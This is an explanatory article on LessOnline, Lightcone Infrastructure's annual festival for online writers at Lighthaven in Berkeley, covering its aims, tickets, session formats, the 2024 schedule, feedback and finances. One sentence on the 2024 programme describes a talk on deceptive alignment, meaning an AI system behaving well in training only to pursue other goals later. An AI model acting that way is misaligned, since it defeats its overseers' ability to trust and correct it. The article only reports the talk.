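# LessOnline: Lightcone's Festival for Online Writers on Rationality and AI Risk

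## What LessOnline is and why Lightcone runs it

LessOnline is a yearly weekend festival for people who write or read blogs and forum posts. It takes place in early summer at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs Lighthaven and the online forum LessWrong, organises the festival.

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI. Much of the public writing on AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction) appears there. Users vote on one another's posts and comments, and the points they collect are called karma. The rationalist community is a loose network of people that formed around the forum and some related blogs. Its members try to reason better and often worry about AI. Most of them joined after reading a popular LessWrong post, Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, or *Harry Potter and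 the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays were also the forum's early core.

Lightcone grew out of the team behind LessWrong. According to EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, it built the version of the forum that launched in 2017 and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. It later bought a hotel in downtown Berkeley, and in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* it announced that it had finished renovating the seven buildings. The campus, Lighthaven, now hosts conferences and residencies, nearly all of them run by others. In its December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone counted only two events that it had organised itself that year: LessOnline and Inkhaven, a month-long residency whose participants publish a post every day.

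### Three festivals

The first LessOnline ran from 31 May to 2 June 2024. Lightcone offered free admission to over 100 writers, most of whom accepted, and sold over 300 tickets, so attendance was probably near 400. About half of the attendees lived in California. Besides Yudkowsky and Alexander, the guests included the philosopher Agnes Callard, the economist Scott Sumner and Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software.

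The second LessOnline ran from 30 May to 1 June 2025, and Lightcone Infrastructure counted over 600 attendees. Alexander announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 373*, calling it "an annual gathering of the online rationalist community".

The third LessOnline took place from 5 to 7 June 2026. Lightcone does not seem to have published a headcount for it. An undated version of Lightcone's website for the festival gives an expected attendance of about 700. The organisers had planned childcare for 2024, but this page rules out any programming for children, so the forecast is probably for 2025 or 2026.

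### The intended audience

The 2024 announcement, *A Festival of Writers Who are Wrong on the Internet*, described an event "celebrating truth-seeking, optimization, and blogging" and a chance to meet people one knew only by a username. Ben Pace, one of the organisers at Lightcone, named three subcultures he hoped to bring together.

Pace began with the aspiring rationalists, people who want to understand how human thinking works and improve it. Some look for new theory about decision-making, and others for practical habits that keep a discussion focused on finding the truth. The readers and writers of rational fiction came next. In this genre, the characters are intelligent, the invented world follows its own rules, and the plot may depend on an estimate that the reader could also have made. Its main forum on Reddit had about 25,000 subscribers in 2024. Pace hoped that the genre's writers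 would go home with ideas for new stories.

The last subculture has no settled name, but Pace called its members public worldview builders, or polymaths. They write long, earnest pieces trying to figure something out, and over the years the pieces add up to a connected picture of the world. Pace thought this kind of writing was once central to the internet, until social media pushed it aside. He also had what he called a strong hunch that all the invited writers practise a common craft of noticing information, fitting it together, and explaining it so that readers understand a little more. If he is right, an economics blogger and a novelist have something to teach each other about method. Pace went on to list bloggers on statistics, history and finance, cartoonists, researchers on genetic enhancement, and researchers in agent foundations, a mathematical branch of AI safety.

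Pace's colleague Raymond Arnold, who helped run the first festival and warned readers that he had an incentive to praise it, compared LessOnline to a concert his mother gave in memory of her own mother. The concert reflected her taste, but it was for everybody, and she invited relatives, old friends and people from the grandmother's church. Arnold said LessWrong began among the economics bloggers, science bloggers and New Atheists then writing online. He saw LessOnline as a family reunion for that older blogosphere, including descendants who had gone in other directions. His example was David Chapman, who by Arnold's account set out to solve many of the same problems as Yudkowsky and called the result "metarationality". Chapman could not come in 2024, but Lightcone later listed him among the outside writers who like to attend.

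Arnold did not want a conference for the rationalist social scene, and he thought the name LessOnline was a mistake because it suggested one. But the announcement included the sentence "We're running a rationalist conference!" and a ticket discount that grew with the buyer's karma. Lightcone seems to have wanted to attract both rationalists and other writers who approach similar questions differently.

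### Smaller gatherings before it

Lightcone had been bringing people together in private for some years. In 2021 Pace organised the Sanity and Survival Summit for about 60 people, some from the rationalist community and some who worked professionally on risks to human survival. He expected to hold it every year. A year later the team organised a successor, Palmcone, at short notice in the Bahamas for 80 to 100 people. Lightcone then opened the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley meant to make such contact permanent. More than 100 people had something like standing access. Lightcone closed the offices as the team pulled back from the professional world of existential-risk work and effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

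Writing already had a place in these meetings. In the December 2024 podcast *The Deep Lore of Lighthaven, with Oliver Habryka (TBC episode)*, Lightcone's head described sessions that began with everyone silently reading a memo and noting their thoughts. They then questioned the memo's author and moved on to a group activity or negotiation. Authors posted their memos beforehand, so people could judge a session by its content instead of just a title and a speaker's name, as in a normal conference programme.

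Unlike all of these, LessOnline sold tickets to anyone. Pace liked that and hoped to keep it even if the format changed. When a LessWrong user asked in 2024 how likely a second festival was, Pace said his estimate had gone from 80% to 50% to 99% before settling at 30%. Much depended on how the weekend went and whether Lightcone could raise money. He and a teammate had also listed about five other serious ideas for events, some closer to workshops or academic conferences, and he could imagine trying one of those next.

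### The case for meeting in person

Pace and Arnold barely mentioned AI risk when they wrote about the festival's purpose. Arnold traced the idea to Manifest, a forecasting festival held at Lighthaven in 2023, which he enjoyed partly because nobody pitched it as a conference for saving the world. The argument based on AI risk comes mainly from two long fundraising posts by Habryka, and it concerns Lighthaven as a whole, with LessOnline included as one of the events held there. Because both posts ask readers for millions of dollars, each step of the argument deserves a close look.

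Habryka made most of the argument in the post that Lightcone Infrastructure published at the end of November 2024. In 2021, the team was interviewing LessWrong users to decide what to build next. Activity on the site had grown four- or fivefold since 2017 by most measures, but more and more users described problems that a website feature would barely help with. They had trouble finding collaborators and getting good feedback as quickly and in as much detail as conversation allows. People had had very little of either during the previous year of lockdown. Lightcone first tried an office and then bought the hotel.

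Habryka thinks that someone who discovers LessWrong and eventually becomes an active intellectual contributor usually takes three to four years to do so, with a lot of in-person contact along the way, talking to friends, getting oriented, and coming to understand the ideas. He qualifies this with "when it happens", because most readers never become contributors.

If that is right, a single event cannot do much alone, and the campus has to retain some of the people who pass through it. Habryka wants people at Lighthaven on four timescales: visitors for a weekend, fellows on programmes of several weeks, visiting fellows for months, and researchers or whole organisations for years. Each group should feed the next. He compares new people to a river and those who stay to the sediment that forms its shore. LessOnline attendees are in the first group. The festival can introduce people and, because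 it is annual, renew acquaintances, but the slow part of the process has to happen elsewhere.

The connection to AI depends on who reads the posts. Habryka expects most of LessWrong's value to come from a very small number of people who learn something important at the right moment, such as a researcher at an AI company who comes to understand a crucial point about how AI systems think. Better contributors should write better posts, some of which should reach people whose decisions matter. In the second post, Lightcone Infrastructure explicitly presented much of its 2025 work as an attempt to help humanity orient itself to transformative AI. Its passage on LessOnline, however, is about bloggers having a good time. The post's strongest claim for in-person contact is about the campus. Habryka guessed that a solid 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area that year took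 place at Lighthaven during one of Lightcone's events. He did not identify these ten conversations, and it is hard to see how anyone could check the number.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

The user interviews are evidence of what people felt they lacked, though Habryka gave no counts and the interviewees were all users of one website. The interviews don't show whether a festival would provide it. A weekend among several hundred writers seems a sensible way to find a collaborator, but detailed feedback on a draft takes longer, and much of it can be given by email.

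A 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a former funder of Lightcone now called Coefficient Giving, offers some outside support for the value of in-person contact. The foundation asked about 350 people, chosen because their work on global catastrophic risks looked promising, what had helped them get involved or become more effective. Lightcone reproduced the number of times respondents put each item in their top four. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours led with 125 mentions. University groups received about 90, effective altruism conferences about 70, LessWrong (excluding Yudkowsky's writing) 40, and Lightcone's other work 15.

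So groups and conferences seem to matter for drawing people into the field. The survey did not cover whether they make anyone think or write better, and it predates LessOnline. In a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted, Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for the foundation, pointed out that the people who answered were there because something had gone well for them, so the method would be poor at picking up harm.

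The estimate of three to four years of in-person contact rests on Habryka's experience alone. He has watched this community for a long time, so his impression deserves some weight. But the people he has seen become contributors were probably keen to begin with, and keen people both write more and attend more in-person events. His impression therefore isn't enough to establish how much difference the contact made.

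Lightcone's own record also provides some evidence against the step. Habryka wrote in the post for Lightcone Infrastructure that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the field of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from public material. Doing so took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all, and the field depended on personal conversations with a few researchers. Lightcone built the AI Alignment Forum to end that dependence, and by 2020, he thought, 20 to 30 hours of reading the best posts was enough for many people. He cited Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, who despite conversations had understood only pieces of the researcher Paul Christiano's agenda until he read an FAQ about it. Hubinger counted that FAQ as a major reason why he later went to work on the agenda. Lightcone's best-documented success was therefore to make in-person contact less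 necessary, though the two claims can be reconciled if reading brings people up to date and spending time with other writers turns them into authors.

The image of the river and the shore describes a plan more than an observed result. The shore was still very small in late 2024, when Habryka listed six people whom the campus supported permanently.

The evidence for the last step, LessWrong's influence on people with power, is better but indirect. Habryka judged that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He also quoted Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the British government's AI summit. On a visit to China, Clifford noticed that officials and researchers there sorted AI risks much as a LessWrong post would, though he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal. Even if the forum were very influential, that would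 not show that the campus had improved what the forum publishes.

A commenter on *Lighthaven East*, a May 2026 post about building a similar campus in Washington, argued that Lighthaven exists to help people think original thoughts, which tend to be politically unacceptable, so a place that produces them well will struggle to deal well with power. This objection applies more to the Washington plan than to LessOnline, because ideas from LessOnline can reach officials later, in writing. But it does mean the festival would take a long time to improve decisions about AI.

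Habryka himself raised a more basic doubt in the 2024 post for Lightcone Infrastructure, where he wrote that the wider social cluster around his organisation has done about as much harm as good, and that he was unsure which was greater. He credits Lightcone with reducing the harm. But a festival that strengthens ties within a community also strengthens whatever the community does, which by his account is not reliably good.

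### Habryka's two-to-three-year test

Habryka wrote for Lightcone Infrastructure in 2024 that Lighthaven's effect should show up in large part as better research and writing on LessWrong and in public discussion generally. He called this a bad approximation of Lightcone's total impact, since much good work never becomes a post, but said that if he saw no improvement at all, something would have gone quite wrong. He thought it was too early to tell and would take another two to three years to find out, which means between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. He didn't specify how to measure quality or which writers to use for comparison.

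Lightcone does not appear to have published a verdict yet. Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 post is an interim report from one year in, and its results are mixed. LessWrong's traffic was at a record, with almost twice as many users as the year before. Traffic is a poor measure of quality, particularly as submissions had more than tripled and many of them broke the forum's rules on AI-generated text. Habryka wrote that the year had brought little evidence of a new kind on whether LessWrong produces intellectual progress, and that he doubted it would persuade anyone the previous decade had not persuaded.

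The most concrete figures are for Inkhaven, whose 41 residents wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong in November 2025. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for the rest, and made up 11 of the top 20. Habryka took this to mean that a resident's post was about twice as likely as another to reach the top 20, but by his own counts it was about three times as likely. The result is more impressive because the residents had to publish every day, which ought to have lowered their average. One user he quoted found the forum livelier than in September, with a much wider range of topics.

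These numbers cover a month of daily writing by people who had paid to do that, and many of them may already have been better than the average LessWrong author. Karma also measures what the forum's users like, which could include posts by people they have met. It would be cleaner to compare each writer's posts from before and after a stay. The same could be done for LessOnline, since the guest lists name many of the writers and most of their work is public.

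## How the weekend works and what was on the programme

Lightcone provides the campus, the meals and a list of well-known guests, but most of the programme comes from attendees, because anyone with a ticket can add a session to a shared schedule. The pseudonymous blogger nomagicpill (2025) wrote that the only things to do at LessOnline are go to sessions or talk to people, and that anyone who likes neither should stay at home.

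### Invitations and tickets

In spring 2024 Pace sent about 80 emails offering writers free admission. He was still looking for others, including the people behind two pseudonymous blogs, The Last Psychiatrist and Hotel Concierge. In *LessOnline (May 31—June 2, Berkeley, CA)*, Pace (2024) set the ticket price for everyone else at $400 minus one cent for each point of LessWrong karma, so a user with 10,000 karma paid $300.

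The full price went up to $500 a few weeks before the first festival. Early tickets cost $450 in 2025, according to Lightcone's announcement, *LessOnline 2025* (2025). In 2026 they cost $550, rising to $675 on 7 April. The later announcements don't mention the karma discount. Lightcone Infrastructure barely broke even on the first festival. It made between $50,000 and $100,000 on the second, which took about half as much work from the core team.

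On the undated version of the festival's website, Lightcone Infrastructure offered volunteers a cheaper ticket, at $350, if they worked three four-hour shifts. It promised to refund the full $350 afterwards to anyone who found that too much. Other visitors could buy a day pass, or cancel a full ticket without penalty until the festival began.

In 2024, the first year, a child's ticket cost $50, and Lightcone planned a daycare from 10am to 7pm at about $10 an hour for parents who booked ahead. Pace hoped to keep some form of childcare going for nine days, through Summer Camp (the informal days after LessOnline) and the forecasting festival Manifest. According to the later website, children of 13 or under needed no ticket, but nothing was organised for them.

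The free tickets put off at least one reader. In the comments on Pace's *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread*, a LessWrong user wrote that hearing about the "over 100 free tickets" made them feel that they wouldn't buy one if they weren't invited. They suggested that Lightcone list the confirmed guests without mentioning who had got in free, as other events do. Pace replied that the invitations helped launch a new event and showed what kind of writing it was for, and that he thought it was good to be open about them. He conceded that these reasons did not address the user's being less likely to come. The user then explained that they did not endorse the feeling, which they blamed on a wish for status, and estimated a 65% chance that they would have bought a ticket anyway if they had been free that weekend.

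This is one person's reaction, and Lightcone went on to sell over 300 tickets, so the openness probably cost it little. (People who stay away for this reason may not leave a comment, though.)

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who had accepted an invitation, raised a different objection under Pace's announcement. The festival's website listed invited and confirmed writers together, using colour to tell them apart, which she found "misleading and mildly manipulative". She asked other users to vote on how clear the list was. Almost all found it easy to understand, which settled most of her concern. Arnold agreed that the list was mildly manipulative but did not think it bad enough to push hard for a change.

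### Kinds of session

Lightcone Infrastructure suggests several formats to people who want to run a session: a debate with someone who disagrees, a reading of a new story, a workshop on a practical skill, a talk with questions, a singalong, a dance or a memo session. The memo session is the least familiar of these and the most directly designed to test an idea.

In a memo session, much as at Lightcone's earlier private meetings, a small group reads an essay of two to six pages and then questions its author. Lightcone advises authors to pick a bold or unexpected thesis that some of the group are bound to reject.

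Habryka took the format from a book about Amazon, whose meetings begin with 15 to 20 minutes of silent reading. In *The Deep Lore of Lighthaven, with Oliver Habryka (TBC episode)*, he said Lightcone applied it strictly at its private summit in 2021. Nobody could schedule a session without a memo of at least two pages, and the organisers asked people to keep sessions to nine or ten participants, because someone in a large audience is not taking part. He also thought memos made people less anxious about missing things, because anyone could read the main arguments later and then find the author.

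Memos are optional at LessOnline. Lightcone had relied on memo sessions at its summit, but they seem to have played a very small part in LessOnline's first year. No entry on the 2024 schedule is labelled as a memo session, and the closest is a reading and discussion of a post about emotions, led by Ruby Bloom of the LessWrong team. Memo sessions may have become more common since.

### How strangers meet

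Many conferences use an app called Swapcard, which lets people book short meetings. Arnold found it good for arranging a lot of meetings, but thought back-to-back half-hour appointments felt like a job fair. For 2024 Lightcone set up a shared Google document called "Names, Faces, and Conversations", where attendees wrote down the questions and ideas on their minds. Others could comment, or add a "+1" if they wanted to talk about one of them, and if several people did, the conversation could become a small group discussion. The programme also included a round of "Speed-Friending" on the Friday, at one minute per person, and another on the Sunday.

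The campus is meant to serve some of the same purpose. Habryka's principle for an event space is "privacy with mutual visibility", which he took from the ranch where Lightcone held the 2021 summit. The ranch had five buildings around a field, and people sat talking on the porches or on couches in the middle. They were too far apart to overhear one another, but anyone could look across and see who was where. Someone walking towards a conversation had 15 or 20 seconds to judge from the speakers' posture whether to join, and Habryka estimated that he turned away about 60% of the time. For people who find such signals hard to read, the organisers acted out four possible answers to "Can I join?" One was yes, but listen without speaking for the first 20 minutes.

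Lighthaven applies this to a much smaller site, with alcoves, firepits and whiteboards in place of porches. *Reflections on Less Online*, an attendee's account of the first festival, describes common areas laid out for conversations of four to eight people, usually near a whiteboard. The attendee spent much more time talking in these areas than at other conventions, where they had mostly listened to speakers.

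Attendees have been asking for some of the efficiency that Arnold wanted to avoid. One complaint that Lightcone reprinted in *LessOnline 2025* asked for a more complete and accessible version of the document, and the organisers said that people repeatedly had trouble finding others for one-to-one conversations. In 2025 they merged the document with the schedule website, which gained profiles, messages and a chat. Attendees could also ask a language model whom they should meet. nomagicpill ignored these features in their first year, relied on chance encounters, and regretted it, because each mismatched conversation took five or ten minutes to leave politely. After the next festival, in *LessOnline 2026*, nomagicpill (2026) credited the app and its built-in model with helping people who had come with a purpose, while those who preferred to could still rely on chance encounters. *lessonline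 2026 improvement ideas*, a post by someone who had attended in 2025, proposed printing a code on each badge that would open the wearer's profile.

### The 2024 schedule

The 2024 LessOnline schedule is still online. It covers eight spaces, from Aumann Hall, which holds 100 people, to a room called Venus, which holds seven. Together they hold 337, and about 400 people were at the festival, so some would have been outside the sessions even if every room had been full.

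The schedule has 154 entries: 18 on Friday, 69 on Saturday and 67 on Sunday. These include a dinner, a "construction period" and four continuations of earlier sessions. The organisers arranged some of the programme weeks ahead. Pace, for example, had a call with the blogger Alkjash, who agreed to prepare two mathematics talks for lay people, and both are on the schedule. Other sessions were improvised. In *Reflections on Less Online*, an attendee describes mentioning that a talk on modifying old video games might be fun, being encouraged by at least one other person to give it, and putting the slides together overnight.

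The share of the programme that was about AI depends on how entries are counted. Eight entries, or 5%, have AI, AGI, TAI (transformative AI) or alignment in the title. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic spoke on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, led a session on polarisation in the debate about AI. Two others were called "Natural Impact Regularization For AI Safety" and "Why it's irrational to worry about AI doom", and the speaker in a fifth argued that love is all you need for AGI and alignment. The remaining three were about AI in the creative arts, generative AI products, and investing with transformative AI in mind.

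A wider rule adds sessions that were evidently about AI whatever their title, and sessions in which someone known mainly for work on AI took questions or talked about the future. That brings in eight more:

- a question session with Hubinger
- a talk and a question session by Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI
- a viewing of a new video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube
- Jesse Hoogland on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn
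- a dialogue on alignment by Zack Davis and John Wentworth
- a discussion of how to flourish in a doomed world
- a session playing with websim, a site where a language model invents web pages

The total is then 16, or about 10%. "Zvi Does His Job" would make it 17 if the job was Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter. Four of the 16 were about using AI, playing with it or making money from it, which leaves about a dozen on safety and risk.

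The rule leaves out several sessions by AI researchers on other subjects. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave one talk on writing song lyrics and another on why people don't fall through the floor. Hubinger also hosted a round of Blood on the Clocktower, a game of bluffing and deduction that has six entries on the programme, almost as many as there are titles that mention AI.

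Slightly more entries were about writing and blogging than about AI. About 18, or 12%, covered how to write, edit, publish or find readers. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, taught editing. Sarah Constantin helped people write their first "fact post", which starts from a question and a search for data instead of an opinion. Agnes Callard spoke on inquisitive writing, Patrick McKenzie on the business of newsletters, and Scott Alexander and Ozy Brennan answered questions about blogging. A few cases are debatable. For example, the count includes Duncan Sabien's "How To Explain Things" but not a session on handling "psychological time", which may have been about fiction. Leaving out the dinner, the construction period and the continuations doesn't change the writing share or the AI share by more than a percentage point.

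AI and writing together account for less than a quarter of the schedule. The rest includes sessions on dating, weightlifting, gene therapy, San Francisco politics and quantum chemistry, as well as a Shabbat service, a Catholic Mass and a dance concert by the Fooming Shoggoths, who set LessWrong posts to AI-generated music. This mix fits Pace and Arnold's account of the festival's purpose, which hardly mentioned AI risk. Someone who chose sessions at random would have heard little about the subject.

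The schedule is incomplete, however. *Reflections on Less Online* mentions a session on goth culture that clashed with a reading by Alexander from his novel *Unsong*, but only the goth session has an entry. Counting entries also gives a talk to a full Aumann Hall the same weight as one to a handful of people, such as the video game talk, which had a tiny audience according to its speaker.

Private conversation matters more, since many people spent their time that way. At the opening of the 2025 festival, Pace advised people not to go to scheduled sessions, because the interesting things happened in the alcoves and around the firepits. According to *Notes from LessOnline 2025* (2025), by a biologist working on human eggs, a common topic was "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The biologist guessed that 80% of attendees worked in software and that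 80% of those worked on AI, which would be nearly two-thirds of everyone present. These figures are one visitor's impression, formed without access to the attendee survey, and could be far off. But even if the true share was half as large, AI was much more prominent among the attendees than on the 2024 schedule.

### The 2025 and 2026 programmes

The full 2025 schedule seems to require a login, and no public copy of the 2026 schedule has been found, so the sessions for those years can't be counted as they were for 2024. Attendees' accounts mention only the sessions that stood out to them.

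Lightcone gave the 2025 festival a theme, "Original Seeing". It comes from a passage in Robert Pirsig's novel *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* that Yudkowsky quoted in his essays. In the passage, a student who can't think of anything to write about her town is told to start with one brick in the front of one building. She then can't stop writing, because she has to look for herself instead of repeating what others have said. In *LessOnline 2025* the organisers encouraged people to work the idea into their sessions and share advice on applying it to their writing. Otherwise they expected the weekend to be much like the first festival, with more people.

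They did add an hour of silence on the Sunday, called Quiethaven, for writing or thinking. Staff enforced it with spray bottles. The open schedule started out mostly empty in 2024, but one person who went both years found it largely full before the 2025 festival began, which makes it harder for someone to have an idea on Saturday and present it on Sunday.

The sessions that people described in 2025 were as varied as before. nomagicpill picked out a Q&A with Scott Sumner, a fitting session for reusable respirators, a talk on embryo selection and a beer tasting. On AI, Daniel Kokotajlo presented *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with colleagues in which superintelligent AI arrives by the end of 2027. In *Notes from LessOnline 2025*, a biologist describes asking him what the most important thing to work on was apart from AI. He answered, "Prediction markets, to predict AI better." Alexander gave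 a talk on forecasting transformative AI from the Book of Revelation, and the novelist Alexander Wales gave another on getting language models to write novels.

nomagicpill wrote that rooms at the 2026 festival were often packed, that some sessions on very specific subjects were nearly empty, and that nobody could escape the topic of AI. One session presented Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, as important to AI going well, and it persuaded nomagicpill to give $500 to his campaign.

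## What attendees reported and what the accounts show

Most attendees who gave Lightcone Infrastructure feedback on LessOnline enjoyed it a great deal. Respondents rated the 2024 festival 8.7 out of 10 on average. When asked whether they would come again, 75% said yes, 23% said maybe and 2% said no. According to Lightcone, 360 people filled in the 2025 feedback form, giving the festival an average of 8.5 and Lighthaven, the venue, 9.1. Lightcone does not seem to have published a survey for 2026.

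### How much the ratings can show

The 2025 survey also gave a net promoter score of 37, which is the percentage of respondents who gave a 9 or 10 minus the percentage who gave 6 or less. The score is a poor measure of how many people were unhappy. It would be 37 if 50% gave a 9 or 10 and 13% gave 6 or less, but also if those figures were 40% and 3%. Among 360 people, that would mean about 47 dissatisfied attendees in the first case and 11 in the second, and either would fit an average of 8.5.

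More than 600 people came in 2025, so at least 240 of them did not reply, and some of those may have been less impressed than the people who did. But if those 240 had given the festival an average of 7, the overall average would still have been 7.9. It is therefore unlikely that most attendees disliked the festival. Lightcone did not say how many people replied in 2024. The drop in the average rating from 8.7 to 8.5 is too small to mean much, especially as the festival had grown by about half.

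A bigger problem is that attendees had chosen a weekend with writers they already liked. Most had paid hundreds of dollars for it, and in 2024 half had travelled from outside California. Nobody surveyed similar readers who stayed at home. The published results also measure enjoyment, and someone could honestly give a 10 to a weekend that didn't change their beliefs or their writing.

When Lightcone emailed the 2024 attendees to announce the next festival, 50 of them, about one in eight, bought tickets before the website was up. Politeness is a less likely explanation for these purchases than for attendees' praise.

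### What the festival earns

LessOnline's finances also suggest that people value it. Lightcone only broke even on the event in 2024, which Habryka attributed to some basic mistakes, but made $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025, or $80 to $170 per attendee. Habryka did not say whether he had subtracted salaries or the rent another group might have paid that weekend.

Lighthaven, the campus that LessOnline depends on, does not quite pay for itself. In 2025 it took in about $3.2 million and cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and donations made up the difference. The festival's profit equalled between an eighth and a quarter of that gap. Lightcone Infrastructure has applied for a property tax exemption that would save it around $300,000 a year, nearly enough to close the gap. But MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that paid about $1.2 million for five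 months at Lighthaven in 2025, is moving its summer programme elsewhere. Habryka wrote that if Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, he expected to shut it down and start selling the campus.

Lighthaven's prices provide some evidence of what the venue is worth to people who run events there. In 2024 Lightcone asked many of its regular clients for the most they would pay, estimated its own extra cost of hosting them, and charged the midpoint between the two. On average the clients valued their events at about twice the extra cost. This is stronger evidence than praise, because clients had a reason to understate the value when a higher answer meant a higher bill. But the figure covers other organisations' conferences and courses, not LessOnline.

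### Conversations and crowding

People who praised the 2024 festival in the survey most often mentioned chance conversations, the comfortable venue, and getting to know other writers. A few comments were about writing itself. One person picked up professional tips from authors they had followed for years, another learned how to find more readers for a blog, and a third liked being somewhere people treated writing as a normal thing to do. Someone who had been to academic psychology conferences, technology conferences, and gaming conventions thought LessOnline was possibly the best of them all, and the only one where talking to strangers seemed likely to lead to a lasting connection.

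Respondents repeatedly complained that they had trouble finding one another and that the campus was crowded. Some found the sessions uneven in quality. Others struggled to join conversations, had fewer good ones than they expected, or were exhausted by Saturday evening. Lightcone chose the roughly 40 comments it published, so they show what kinds of complaints people had but not how common each one was.

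How easily attendees found good conversation probably depended a lot on who they were. In *Guess I’m A Rationalist Now* (2025), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist with a widely read blog, described the weekend as the largest "conversational archipelago" he had ever taken part in, and thought this was the real point of the event. He could walk only about five feet before someone noticed his name tag and asked him a question, and crossing from one building to another could take hours.

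nomagicpill, who was not famous, had to go looking. They had some conversations in 2025 that they called horrible, and they went home with phone numbers and new followers but no lasting friendships. (A handful of people they knew probably did make some.) They did not put this down to snobbery. Only twice did they feel that anyone was using a name or reputation to gain status. Badges carried people's names and not their employers, so nomagicpill sometimes talked to someone for half an hour before discovering that they held a prestigious job. They compared this to a blinded interview. It is a small point in favour of the festival as a place to think, since it is easier to judge an argument when you don't yet know how important its author is, though it can't have worked for the best-known guests.

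Lightcone had expected the crowding. Before the first festival, one of the organisers predicted in *some thoughts on LessOnline* that a crowd of 200 to 400 would keep much of the feel of Lightcone's 60-person retreats, but would be less cosy, and that any given stranger would be somewhat less likely to be someone you wanted to talk to for hours. *Reflections on Less Online* suggests that this went fairly well in 2024. The attendee thought the size was close to ideal, because there was always someone new to meet but you also kept running into people you had already met. At larger conventions, two people often can't continue an interesting conversation because they never find each other again. The attendee worried about growth, having seen other conventions gradually become overcrowded.

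The same attendee came back in 2025 and did find it more crowded. The courtyard was packed, but other parts of the campus were mostly empty. Aaronson recalled that the organisers urged people to skip sessions that year, partly because the rooms were too small. Respondents still gave the venue its 9.1 that year, so crowding seems to have been only an annoyance for most of them.

Other complaints were practical. *Reflections on Less Online* asked for microphones, lecterns and session recordings, and *lessonline 2026 improvement ideas* proposed negotiating a group rate with a nearby hotel for people who could not afford the trip. The 2024 attendee estimated that 80–90% of the people there were men, which they found sad but did not know how to change. They noticed more women in 2025, and others they spoke to thought this was mostly because more people had brought their partners.

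### Whether people thought differently afterwards

Aaronson's post describes the most prominent case of someone changing after LessOnline. Lightcone cited it in its fundraiser, joking that the event had caused him to decide he was a rationalist. Aaronson wrote that he now accepted the label but that all his beliefs were the same as before. He had once found the rationalists' preoccupation with AI bizarre, but he had already dropped that objection because of AI's progress, and by 2025 he was spending some of his time on alignment research.

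His remaining reasons for keeping his distance were social. He was a married professor with children, and the rationalists had seemed to be mostly people in their twenties living in group houses. They also reminded him a little of a cult, with Yudkowsky as its guru, and he was afraid that colleagues and strangers online would sneer at him for joining. At Lighthaven he saw toddlers running around, went to a session on parenting, and watched people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else. He could not easily have learned this about the community from reading blogs, but it doesn't bear on whether the community is right about AI.

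The first thing Aaronson did after declaring himself a rationalist was argue heatedly with Alexander, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others. They argued about his suggestion that living minds may differ from computer programs in a way that matters for consciousness and free will, because a program can be copied and rewound and a brain perhaps can't. He picked this subject partly because it was where he disagreed most with the people around him. He did not report that anyone changed their mind, but his account shows that a new member could attack a common view on his first day and enjoy it.

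*Notes from LessOnline 2025*, written by a biologist, also differs somewhat from the majority view. The biologist found the general mood about AI pretty grim and agreed that superintelligent AI was likely within a decade. But they put the chance that the AI boom would stall first at about a third, and concluded that it was still worth investing in biology research that might take 20 years to produce results. They had come straight from their PhD ceremony at Harvard, ready, as they put it, to start worrying about existential risk, so the festival explains little of their interest in it.

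nomagicpill reported a stronger effect at the 2026 festival. They wrote that in 2025 some people had still been wary of the idea that AI would soon match humans in every area, and that the 2026 festival convinced many who had not already accepted it. nomagicpill left with a stronger sense of foreboding than any other AI-related event had given them. They gave several causes, including the conversations, an "osmosis of ideas and general sentiments", and AI's continued improvement along the trends people were already watching.

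An attendee who changes their mind because of an argument or a trend has probably learned something, but osmosis would spread a mistaken view just as well, and a weekend among several hundred people who mostly share a worry is a good setting for it. The account doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed, and it is one person's impression of everyone else. It may also exaggerate how much of the weekend was about AI. nomagicpill wrote that the subject was never more than five feet away, but only five of the 21 topics on their shortened list of conversations are plainly about it. The others include lucid dreaming, Mormons' love of sugar, and whether to pat someone on the back during a hug.

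One of the five, a session about Alex Bores, led nomagicpill to give $500 to his congressional campaign, the clearest action that anyone has reported. The session persuaded someone to act on AI risk within days or weeks, much faster than the three to four years that Habryka thinks it takes to make a contributor. Whether it improved their judgement depends on whether the case for Bores was sound, and a session arguing for a candidate is not the best place to assess that.

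Some attendees thought the main effect was on their motivation. nomagicpill found it useful to be around so many ambitious people because it made them feel they weren't doing enough. *Reflections on Less Online* reports that Lighthaven removed most of the small chores that normally occupy the writer's attention. Food, snacks and supplies were always at hand, so the writer felt free to think. The writer also gave two talks in 2024, and later said both happened because other people pushed them to do it.

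Their second visit was more disappointing. They had lost their job, and they spent a good part of their savings on the trip because the first one had done so much for their motivation. They caught a cold in the days after LessOnline, gave no talks, and felt like a spectator. The few people they had approached about work did not get back to them. They still enjoyed much of it. If the benefit comes from other people's encouragement, it may not last long after the event, and it is easy to miss out on.

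### Traces in later work

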